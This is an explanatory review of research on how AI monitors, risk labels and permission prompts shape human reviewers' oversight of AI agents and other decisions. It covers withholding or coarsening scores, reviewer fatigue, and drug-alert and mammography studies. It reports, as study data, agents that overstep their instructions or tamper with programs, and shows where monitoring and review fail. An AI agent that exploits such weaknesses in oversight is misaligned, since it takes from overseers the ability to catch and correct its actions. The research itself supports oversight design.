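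In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% who are severely ill, 1 for the 30% who have a mild condition, and −3 for the other 60%, whom it harms. Without AI advice, the doctor investigates before deciding, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient. Subtracting 0.244 for her effort leaves 0.120.

Now an AI system tells her which patients are severely ill, and she treats them. Treatment would harm two in three of the rest, so she treats none of them and no longer thinks it worth investigating which ones have the mild condition. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, which is 17.6% less than before, but she is better off because she saves all the effort of investigating. Although all the advice was true, the loss falls on the patients with mild conditions whom she would otherwise have found.

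Advice can also draw attention to the wrong distinction. In a second example, a person sorts cases into three serious categories, each worth 30 for a correct answer, and a routine one worth 5. Without advice, she concentrates on telling the serious categories apart. When advice makes the routine category more likely in most cases, she starts using it and gives less attention to the serious ones. The loss here is only about 0.6%, so a designer would need to know the size of such effects before acting on them.

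Chen and colleagues show that more informative advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better, and that making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse. A clear but incomplete summary may satisfy the reviewer enough to stop her from looking further. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records as well as final decisions. Comparing approval rates wouldn't reveal that reviewers opened fewer files after a designer added a risk score.

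Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible truths. This result depends on how they count effort. In their model, once a score has made a reviewer 70% sure, reaching 80% takes her less effort than it would from scratch. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) instead models effort as depending only on her own investigation. Apart from at most one borderline case, the reviewer in this model either investigates and follows her own finding, or doesn't investigate and follows the outside signal.

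Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time when she investigates, and she values the effort of investigating at 12 percentage points of accuracy. She relies on the score instead of investigating once it is right more than 68% of the time, so a score that is right 70% of the time lowers her accuracy from 80% to 70%. She is the reviewer in the earlier table who investigated only when the score gave no lead. Her behaviour is rational under one account of effort but impossible under the other, and designers would have to observe their own reviewers to know which account fits.

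### What the designer has to know

Withholding detail can backfire if the designer misjudges how costly attention is. The dose example gives the average squared error for three fixed policies at different values of κ:

| Attention cost κ | Full disclosure | One in six wrong doses labelled "leave" | All right doses labelled "raise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
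| 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Downplaying at this rate beats full disclosure only when κ is between 0.5 and about 0.74. If attention takes less effort than that, the designer introduces errors without any benefit. If it takes more, the pharmacist stops keeping the three labels apart and does worse than she would with full disclosure. Exaggerating works over a wider range, up to 1.5, but beyond that she ignores the labels altogether. The best policy is close to the point at which she gives up, because the designer withholds only as much as he must to keep her attention. κ differs between reviewers, and it rises during the day if they tire, so labels that work in the morning could fail by the afternoon.

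The designer must also know which issue matters. In the example of safety and style, he gains by withholding material on style because he knows that safety is worth more. But if an agent that tampers with a program also tends to write in an odd style, withholding that material may remove the clue that would have made the reviewer suspicious.

Withholding also conflicts with showing a short label and letting the reviewer open the full record on request. If opening the record takes no effort, she has the same options as under full disclosure, so the label changes nothing in these models. Withholding works only if she can't easily get the full record, though the designer could still store it for investigators.

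The reviewer must also be able to trust that the labels follow a fixed rule. Bloedel and Segal show that a designer who chooses each message after seeing the case is tempted to exaggerate, even if he shares the reviewer's aims. She learns to discount his messages, and he can at most tell her which of the two actions is better. Having a program apply a fixed labelling rule removes this temptation, as long as nobody adjusts the rule whenever a case seems urgent.

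Even then, the pharmacist has to work out what each label means. If the designer puts the label "raise" on all the doses that are already correct, the pharmacist should realise that half of the doses with that label need no correction, and raise them all by only half a unit. If she takes the label at face value and raises them by a full unit, the average squared error is 0.33 instead of 0.17. That is worse than the 0.22 she would reach under full disclosure when κ is between 1/2 and 2.

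## The case for coarse categories when reviewers misjudge evidence

A reviewer can pay full attention to a risk score and still misjudge what it means. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants responded too little to the AI system's predictions, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Presenting the score differently might help such a reviewer even if concentrating harder would not.

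Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose in *Calibrated Coarsening* that designers merge scores into a few categories and place the cutoffs where the reviewer's bias does the least damage. Designers already use categories, but often choose them by rule of thumb. For example, a dental program shows the risk of disease in three colours, and automated mortgage systems in the United States return verdicts such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

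### How a merged label can correct a decision

Suppose a reviewer decides whether to block an agent's action, and allowing a harmful action is as bad as blocking a harmless one. She should then block any action that is more likely than not to be harmful. Her reasoning is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% probability, and a Bayesian adds new evidence to her current log-odds.

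After reading the log, the reviewer is at −1, or about 27%. The monitor then gives one of two equally likely warnings. The weaker carries evidence of 1.5 and the stronger carries 4. (It could also have sent a reassuring signal, but this example concerns only warnings.) The reviewer gives the monitor's evidence half its proper weight:

| | Weaker warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct log-odds | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
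| Correct probability of harm | 62% | 95% |
| Reviewer's log-odds | −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Reviewer's probability of harm | 44% | 73% |

If she sees the exact evidence, she accepts the stronger warning and blocks the action, but she wrongly rejects the weaker one. Suppose the designer instead labels both warnings "high". If her belief is the average of the two she would otherwise have held, she puts the risk at about 58% and accepts both. Her decisions after a warning are then right 79% of the time instead of 67%, matching a perfect Bayesian.

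The label sometimes makes the reviewer's estimate less accurate. After a stronger warning, she now puts the risk at 58%, further from the correct 95% than her earlier 73%. This does no harm because she blocks the action either way. But the designer has to withhold the exact evidence until she decides, or her estimate will fall back to 44% when the warning is weaker.

Dreyfuss and Hoong define a disagreement region as the set of signals on which a biased reviewer would act differently from a correct Bayesian. The designer merges these signals with neighbouring ones on which both would act the same way, so that the neighbouring signals shift the reviewer towards the right decision.

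### When the designer knows the reviewer's own reading

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, the reviewer has a private reading of the case, r, and the designer has the AI signal, s. They want the same decisions, but the designer judges those decisions using correct Bayesian beliefs, while the reviewer's beliefs may be wrong. The designer announces a fixed rule for labelling signals in advance, and under this rule a higher signal never gets a lower label.

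The model allows many kinds of bias, including correlation neglect and giving the AI signal too much or too little weight. The main restriction is that the reviewer must not update in the wrong direction, for example by treating a higher risk score as reassuring. Her beliefs must also change smoothly with her own reading and with the score.

The result for a known r also assumes that when the designer merges several scores, the reviewer's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs she would have had after seeing each one. The weights can be wrong, but they can't be negative and must add up to one, so the label "high" can't alarm her more than the highest score it covers. Her belief must also rise smoothly as the designer raises either end of a category.

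The weights in the worked example are correct, but the conclusion would still hold with some errors in them. For instance, if the reviewer treated "high" as a single piece of evidence, worth about 2.3, and halved that weight, she would arrive at 54% and still block.

Under these assumptions, if the reviewer's bias puts her threshold in the wrong place, a two-way split always beats full disclosure, and no ordered policy with more categories can improve on the best two-way split.

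The proof gradually lowers the cutoff between two labels. Suppose the reviewer misreads the evidence and blocks cases that score above 80, when she should block those above 60. The designer starts by labeling scores above 80 "high" and the rest "low". She makes the same decisions with these labels as she would with the exact scores. He then lowers the cutoff to 79. If this step is small enough, she still blocks "high" cases and approves "low" ones, so she now correctly blocks the cases between 79 and 80. He can keep lowering the cutoff until it reaches 60 or until "high" covers so many weak scores that she stops blocking those cases.

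A reviewer who trusts the program too much is easier to correct. Suppose she blocks when the score is above 40, although she should block only above 60, and would approve if she had no score at all. The designer can label scores up to 60 "low" and higher scores "high". She approves when she sees "low" because it is more reassuring than no information, and she blocks when she sees "high" because she would have blocked at any score in that category. In this model, coarse categories can therefore fully correct automation bias, but they can fully correct the opposite bias only if it isn't too strong.

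Merging can also fail when the neighbouring signal is too weak. If the stronger warning in the example carried evidence of 2.2 instead of 4, the reviewer's two beliefs would be 44% and 52%. The average is 48%, so she would reject both warnings if they shared a label. She would then be right only 30% of the time after a warning, compared with 57% if she saw the exact evidence.

Braghieri (*Paternalistic Information Design*, 2026) identifies two conditions that categories must meet to remove all the harm from biased updating. They must be "safe", so that the reviewer acts correctly despite her bias, and "lossless", so that merging doesn't remove distinctions that good decisions require. The label in the original example meets both, but it is no longer safe when the stronger warning is reduced to 2.2. Braghieri also finds that biased updating is hardest to mitigate in decisions where information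 is most valuable to a correct Bayesian, which limits the method where designers would most like to use it.

### When he doesn't know it

A designer rarely knows what risk the reviewer inferred from the log before the warning appeared. Suppose that on another action she starts at log-odds of −1.8, or about a 14% probability of harm, and the two warnings are still equally likely. The correct probability is then 43% after the weaker warning and 90% after the stronger one, so she should reject the first and accept the second. Despite her bias, she does this if she sees the evidence. With the merged label, she puts the risk at 40% and rejects both, which lowers her accuracy from 74% to 34%. The label omits information she needs here, because the correct decision differs between the two warnings.

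Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore look for one cut to use on every case. Their approximate rule is to put it where the AI signal alone would justify acting. If blocking a harmful action is worth b and blocking a harmless one costs c, someone who knew only the score would block when

p > c/(b + c)

The cut is at 50% when b and c are equal, and at 10% when the benefit of blocking a harmful action (b) is nine times the loss from blocking a harmless one (c). In the invented example with 1,000 actions, the risk falls to 10% somewhere in the top 100, because the actions ranked 51 to 100 have an average risk of only 6%.

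Moving the cut between "low" and "high" changes the recommendation for scores between the old and new cuts, and it changes how convincing both labels are. If the designer raises the cut from 50% to 60%, "high" becomes a stronger warning and "low" becomes a weaker reassurance. The reviewer follows the labels only when her own reading of the case isn't too strong in either direction, so she will now follow them on a somewhat different set of cases.

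Let t* be the best cut and t̂ the one given by the rule. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that

|t* − t̂| ≤ Cε

where C is a constant and ε limits two sources of error. The first source is a shift in the cases on which the reviewer follows the labels. It is small if her response barely changes with the cut or if few cases lie close to the point at which she would override a label. The second is a difference between the cases on which she follows the labels and cases in general. The result also assumes that accuracy, or whatever payoff the designer uses, has a single well-defined peak as he moves the cut.

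Dreyfuss and Hoong expect both errors to be small in many settings. Few people would react differently to a cutoff at 52% than at 50%, and if reviewers override labels about equally often in both directions, the remaining cases should be fairly typical. That balance may be less plausible for an AI agent whose actions are nearly all harmless, because a reviewer might override many "high" labels and almost no "low" ones.

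The rule only selects among two-way splits. It doesn't guarantee that the best split beats exact scores when r is unknown, because merging scores under one label can correct some decisions and introduce errors in others. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat this as an empirical question, and in their experiment with loan specialists, labels that split the scores at 50% beat exact scores.

The rule is most reliable when the reviewer knows nothing relevant that the program doesn't. In one simulation of correlation neglect, the reviewer's reading and the AI signal have a correlation of 0.8 after accounting for the truth. She would decide best by following the score alone, but she also gives weight to her own reading. A label helps her follow the score, unless her own reading is strong enough to override the label. Automation would be more accurate, so the label is mainly useful where the law or an organisation's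 rules require a person to decide.

### How many categories, and where to cut

*Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) studies how to use a limited number of categories when the reviewer updates correctly. Let θ be the quantity being categorised, such as a risk between 0 and 1, and let u(m) be the value of her decision when she learns from a label that the average of θ is m. If she and the designer share aims, u is convex, because better information can't make her decisions worse.

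The best categories are then consecutive intervals, separated by cuts c₁, c₂ and so on. Lyu and colleagues show that they must satisfy two conditions, which they call dual expectations:

mₖ = E[θ | cₖ₋₁ ≤ θ < cₖ]

cₖ = ∫ x u″(x) dx / ∫ u″(x) dx, with both integrals running from mₖ to mₖ₊₁

Under the first condition, each label's meaning is the average of the values it covers, weighted by how common they are. Under the second, each cut is an average of the values between two neighbouring labels' meanings, weighted by the curvature u″, which is high where finer information would improve decisions most.

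If every value of θ is equally common and the designer wants to minimise squared error, both weights are constant and the best categories have equal widths. A category of width w leaves an average squared error of w²/12, so K categories of width 1/K leave

1/(12K²)

With a single category, the error is 1/12. Two categories remove 75% of it, three remove 89%, four remove 94% and ten remove 99%, so adding categories beyond the first few reduces the error only slightly further.

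The cuts move when some values are more common than others. Suppose low values are more common, with density 2(1 − θ), and the designer wants two categories. The cut that minimizes squared error is about 0.38, halfway between the category averages of 0.18 and 0.59. The lower category is narrower but contains 62% of the cases.

The best cuts between risk categories can be at risk levels that few actions have, because cuts are most useful where the reviewer's decision should change. Suppose the reviewer should always block actions above a 10% risk and never block those below it. If she updates as a correct Bayesian and has no information of her own, she needs only two categories, split at 10%. More categories become useful if the right threshold varies, perhaps because blocking some actions does more harm than blocking others. The extra cuts should then be near the most common thresholds, even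 if most actions have a risk below 1%.

Lyu and colleagues show that when frequency and curvature are both log-concave, and so each have a single peak, the narrowest category lies near or between the two peaks, and categories widen on either side of it. The best category boundaries therefore depend on the decision. As they point out, a summary of a research report for the head of engineering should differ from one for the chief executive.

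Two common rules of thumb for setting categories would work badly for the invented agent. Three categories of equal width would put at least 940 of the 1,000 actions in the lowest category. Three categories with equal numbers of actions would put the 50 riskiest actions, 14 of which are harmful, in a group of 333 with an average risk of about 6%. If the designer instead sets the boundaries after the 50th and 200th riskiest actions, the categories have average risks of 28%, 3.3% and 0.1%.

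For a correct Bayesian with a convex u, an extra category can't hurt, so the theory gives no reason to stop at three except the effort of using more. It also suggests that stopping there can lose very little. But extra categories can do harm if the reviewer is biased. In the worked example, splitting "high" back into weaker and stronger warnings would bring back the error. Before splitting a category, a designer should therefore check that the reviewer acts correctly on both halves.

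The best cuts change again if a label also determines whether the reviewer investigates. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a human decision-maker who can pay for a review before deciding. The best labels target the beliefs at which a review starts or stops being worthwhile to her. They can combine cases that she would decide differently without a review. For example, a designer might label risks of 40% and 60% "investigate", mainly to get her to look into both.

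### Categories that can be audited

Ordered categories are easy to explain and check. An auditor who knows the cutoffs can take any score and see whether it got the right label. This is much harder if a policy assigns labels at random or gives the same label to separate ranges of scores.

*Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines what a designer loses by using only ordered categories. In one example, students' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The better of two companies hires students whose average it expects to be at least 80, and the other hires those whose average it expects to be at least 40. The school gets a payoff of 1 for each student the better company hires and 0.9 for each student the other hires.

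The school's best policy is to give an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to everyone else. Students with an A then have an expected average of exactly 80, so the better company hires all of them. Students with a B have an expected average of exactly 40. The school earns 0.925 per student but would find this policy hard to defend to the students with a B. An ordered policy with a single cut at 80 earns 0.92, so the school loses very little by being transparent.

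The loss can be much larger. *Explainable Information Design* proves that the best ordered policy achieves at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted policy with the same number of labels, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The theorem applies when the designer's payoff is never negative and depends only on the average each label implies. It also assumes that reviewers update correctly on the labels, so it provides no guarantee for biased reviewers.

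Lyu and colleagues show that if u is convex, a designer loses nothing by using ordered categories when the reviewer shares the designer's aims and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Ordered categories mainly restrict designers who want to steer reviewers. They would rule out the random mislabelling in the pharmacist example, where some wrong doses got the label "leave".

Finding the exact best ordered cuts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem in a reasonable time. In practice, designers can get as close to the optimum as they like if small changes in a label's average cause only small changes in their payoff. When the payoff jumps at certain thresholds, *Explainable Information Design* gives an efficient method that guarantees half of the best payoff possible without the restriction to ordered cuts.

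### Reviewers who are afraid to contradict the program

A clear label can also cause mistakes. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider people who face an extra penalty for being wrong after going against a recommendation. Their policy, which Dreyfuss and Hoong describe as another form of coarsening, merges extreme signals into firm recommendations but shows the signals in the middle exactly, without a recommendation.

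Suppose a reviewer's loss is 1 for an ordinary mistake and 1.5 for a mistake made by going against the program's recommendation. The program recommends approving an action, but she thinks there is a 55% chance that the action is harmful. Her expected loss is 0.55 if she approves it and 0.45 × 1.5, or about 0.68, if she blocks it. She therefore approves an action that she thinks is probably harmful and would have blocked without the recommendation.

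On uncertain cases, McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold recommendations, while Dreyfuss and Hoong would give a definite "high" or "low". The best policy depends on why the reviewer makes mistakes. If she relies too much on her own reading of the evidence, a definite label can move her toward the right decision on a borderline case. If she is afraid to contradict the program, the same label can stop her from using what she knows.

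### Reviewers with different biases

The main objection to calibrated coarsening is that a cut that helps one reviewer can harm another. In the worked example, the effect of merging the two warnings depends on the weight the reviewer gives to the monitor's evidence:

| Weight (1 is correct) | With exact evidence, she accepts | With the merged label, she accepts | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
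| Below 0.25 | Neither warning | Neither warning | No difference |
| 0.25 to 0.36 | Only the stronger | Neither warning | Exact evidence |
| 0.36 to 0.67 | Only the stronger | Both warnings | Merged label |
| Above 0.67 | Both warnings | Both warnings | No difference |

Suppose a team has one reviewer with a weight of 0.5 and another with a stronger bias of the same kind, a weight of 0.3. With exact evidence, each is right 67% of the time after a warning. Merging raises the first reviewer's accuracy to 79% but lowers the second's to 21%, so the team's average falls from 67% to 50%.

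Dreyfuss and Hoong propose setting a separate cutoff for each reviewer. The designer uses a reviewer's past decisions to estimate how strong her own reading of a case must be before she overrides each label, then predicts which cutoff would make her most accurate. Because the designer may have only a few decisions from each reviewer, Dreyfuss and Hoong's statistical model also uses data from reviewers with similar characteristics. The model predicted that personal cutoffs would raise the accuracy of the loan specialists in their experiment by an average of 2.5 percentage points over a common cutoff. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a two-stage trial in which loan officers' decisions in the first stage determine their cutoffs in the second.

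Setting different cutoffs for each reviewer has practical drawbacks. The same action could be "high" for one reviewer and "low" for her colleague, which would confuse them if they discussed it. The estimates of each reviewer's biases may also go out of date as reviewers gain experience. And if the model uses demographic characteristics to predict those biases, as Dreyfuss and Hoong's can, an employer may find it hard to justify showing different labels to men and women.

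A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to know that the reviewer is wrong to discount the monitor's warnings. Suppose the monitor exaggerates its evidence by a factor of two, so that the warnings are really worth 0.75 and 2. A reviewer who halves them is then right, and with exact evidence she correctly rejects the weaker warning and accepts the stronger one. Merging the warnings makes her accept both and lowers her accuracy from 65% to 58%.

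The reviewer's decisions look the same whether she is biased or the monitor's warnings are exaggerated. To find out which, the designer has to check how often the actions that trigger the weaker warnings are harmful.

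## The case for sending fewer cases

Better labels change how a reviewer reads a case, but she still has to read every case the designer sends. If she reads less carefully as the number of cases grows, sending more can reduce the number of errors she catches, even when each extra case is worth reviewing.

### Where the number of errors caught peaks

Suppose the designer sends the n riskiest cases, and S(n) of them are harmful. If the reviewer stops a share r(n) of the harmful cases she reads, she catches

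S(n) · r(n)

As n grows, S(n) rises or stays level, while r(n) falls once she has more cases than she can read with care. If both change smoothly, the product peaks where

S′(n)/S(n) = −r′(n)/r(n)

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in coverage from sending one more case, and the right-hand side is the proportional loss of care. For the invented agent with 1,000 actions a day and one reviewer, the figures are:

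| Actions sent | Harmful actions among them | Share she catches | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 80% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 17 | 80% | 13.6 |
| 200 | 19 | 40% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 8% | 1.6 |

Sending the reviewer 100 actions instead of 50 adds 21% more harmful actions without making her less careful. Going from 100 to 200 adds only another 12% and halves her catch rate.

The peak falls exactly at her capacity because of how the example models her care. When she receives more than 100 actions, she catches 80/n of the harmful ones, where n is the number she receives, so the number caught is 80 times the share of those actions that are harmful. With a good ranking, that share is highest at the top of the list and falls as she receives more actions. If the ranking were worthless, the share would stay at 2%, and she would catch 1.6 a day whether she received 100 actions or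 1,000. Most of the benefit of sending fewer cases therefore depends on having a good monitor.

The result also depends on how quickly the reviewer's care declines as her load grows. If doubling the load to 200 lowered her catch rate only to 72%, she would catch 13.7 harmful actions, and the longer list would be slightly better.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the limit on careful review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the time each one needs and C is the time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip cases or hurry. (Above 100 actions, the invented reviewer's catch rate is 80% times C/(VL).) Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. This is evidence from real decisions that less time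 per case makes review worse, although examining patents is very different from approving an agent's commands.

Hiring more reviewers doesn't help for long if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping the load that institutions admit for review, using features that anyone can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. Submissions above the cap would wait, whereas with a risk filter on an AI agent, the actions that the designer doesn't send to reviewers go ahead without review.

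### A simulated reviewer who tires

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the trade-off on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder or deploying a program. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalates actions at or above a threshold and lets the others run. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

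r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of actions the reviewer can review before she starts to tire. Up to that point she never makes a mistake. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If C is 25, her reliability is 50% at her 50th review and 20% at her 65th.

A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or the reviewer wrongly approves it. Turan varied the threshold and found the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

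| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and acknowledges that the peak below full escalation follows directly from it. Three AI personas labelled the actions' risk, and no panel of human reviewers took part. Turan prompted one persona to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, with the pragmatic persona calling 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The simulation used Turan's own labels to determine which actions were dangerous.

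The best rates are also specific to this set of actions. Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. In the invented example, where 2% of actions are harmful, the best rate is 10%.

Even so, a designer in the simulation sometimes does better by sending the reviewer more actions than she can handle well. With a capacity of 10, the best policy sends her 80. A tired reviewer in this model still stops one dangerous action in five, whereas none are stopped if the guard lets them run. Exceeding her capacity therefore helps as long as the extra actions are dangerous often enough.

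### Sending only part of a case

A designer can also reduce how much a reviewer reads in each case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that scores every aspect of a document, and ask which few aspects a human should also judge.

It might seem best to pick the aspects on which the AI's scores are furthest from the human's. But if the AI always scores clarity two points too high, a program can subtract the two points without asking anyone. Human judgment is most useful where the AI's scores don't predict it and where it affects the final decision. When the relationships are linear and each aspect has a single score, the value of asking about aspect j is

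βⱼ² · Var(Hⱼ⊥)

Hⱼ⊥ is the part of the human's score that the AI's scores can't predict, Var(Hⱼ⊥) is how much that part varies between cases, and βⱼ is its effect on the outcome. Suppose one aspect has an effect of 1 and an unpredictable variance of 0.2, and another has an effect of 0.5 and a variance of 3. Their values are 1² × 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the designer should ask about the second aspect, even though its effect is smaller.

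Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict a paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. Predictions based only on aspect scores from GPT-5-mini, one of three models they tried, were off by about 0.70 points on average. Human judgments on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481. Combining the AI's scores with human judgments on three aspects reduced it to 0.475.

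The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper (the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance), so a fixed list would have done equally well here. But the choice of aspects mattered. Choosing two or three at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. Choosing the two aspects on which the AI and the humans seemed likely to disagree most increased it by 0.08 to 0.14 points.

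The original reviewers in this test had assessed whole papers, and a language model later extracted their views on each aspect from what they wrote, so none of them did less work. Tan and colleagues therefore claim no saving in hours, and they point out that reading a paper takes about as long however many questions the reviewer has to answer afterwards.

The rule can also miss rare problems that matter for safety. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human scores for it barely varied and the rule never selected it. For the same reason, if agents almost never exposed passwords, the rule might never select password exposure for human review. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which aspects a human must always judge. In their test, always having a human judge ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy.

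### Hospitals that cut their alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, duplicate orders and drugs that interact badly. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts in the 23 studies covered by the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Between 29% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The clearest figures come from orders that triggered a single alert:

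| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts shown | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate-order alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. The rate could have risen without clinicians becoming more attentive. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced roughly these figures. This remains possible because the hospital could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in its earlier data.

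The other alerts offer a better test of fatigue, because the hospital left them unchanged. If fewer interruptions had made clinicians more attentive, they should have accepted more of these alerts too. But acceptance of duplicate-order alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. Perhaps the cut was too small to help, as about one order in six still triggered an alert. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it can't show whether losing the interaction alerts caused any.

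Hospitals can also keep their alerts and sort them by severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared one hospital that did this with one that did not. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second. Other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the gap, and a rate of exactly 100% raises the possibility that the software didn't let clinicians override those alerts. A high severity rating doesn't guarantee attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study by Edrees and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 87.3% of the most severe interaction alerts.

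Careful selection may work better than a simple severity threshold. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices whose software had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, about ten times Bayview's rate after its change, though the settings differ in many other ways. Even among the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, 68% of a sample of overrides were appropriate.

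### One radiologist or two

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast screening that measured patient outcomes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI score determined whether a mammogram got one reading or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

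The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or roughly 82 cases against 93 with about 53,000 women in each group. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not worse, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance.

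AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they detected 29% more cancers without an increase in false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

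MASAI shows that a hospital can move human effort away from low-risk cases without missing more cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that those cases could go unread. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on the images, which may account for some or all of the extra cancers found.

### Permission prompts

The most detailed figures on AI agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, but an earlier Anthropic article put it at 93%. In the company's test with paid testers, each person faced only one dangerous command, which replaced the text of a real prompt partway through the session. The drop in the share of commands blocked, from 17% early on to 5% after 50 or more prompts, therefore compares different testers.

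If the whole decline came from the number of prompts, a designer who kept testers in the early range could withhold up to 70% of the dangerous commands from review, and testers would still catch more of them overall. But testers who click quickly also reach their 50th prompt sooner, so some of the decline may reflect who was still being tested. Even early in a session, testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so sending fewer prompts would not by itself have made them good reviewers, at least in a test environment where none of their own work was at risk.

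A shorter list may leave out more of the dangerous actions, as results from Anthropic's automatic classifier illustrate. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding a slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic's product blocks the flagged actions, but a designer could send them to a reviewer instead. The second check would then reduce her false alarms from 850 to 40 for every 10,000 harmless actions, but it would also reduce the share of dangerous actions reaching her from 93.4% to 83%. The shorter list is better if it makes her at least an eighth more likely to catch each dangerous action she sees, which seems likely given how much more attentive the testers were early on.

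Users who get too many prompts can also switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' problems with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

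*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against withholding cases just because users always approve them, since repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Filtering is meant to reduce inattention, but a filter that learned from such approvals would withhold the kinds of cases that users had approved without paying attention.

One experiment found no benefit from sending people fewer cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. For another group, an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and participants who decided on the remaining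 ten blocked 53.9% of the seven. Both groups decided on all seven, so if extra prompts made people less careful, the group with fewer decisions should have blocked at least as many.

The experiment was too brief to test fatigue, because participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions. They may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, since 88% of those who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, Yan's result suggests that removing harmless cases won't improve decisions on the rest unless reviewers were deciding badly because they had too many cases.

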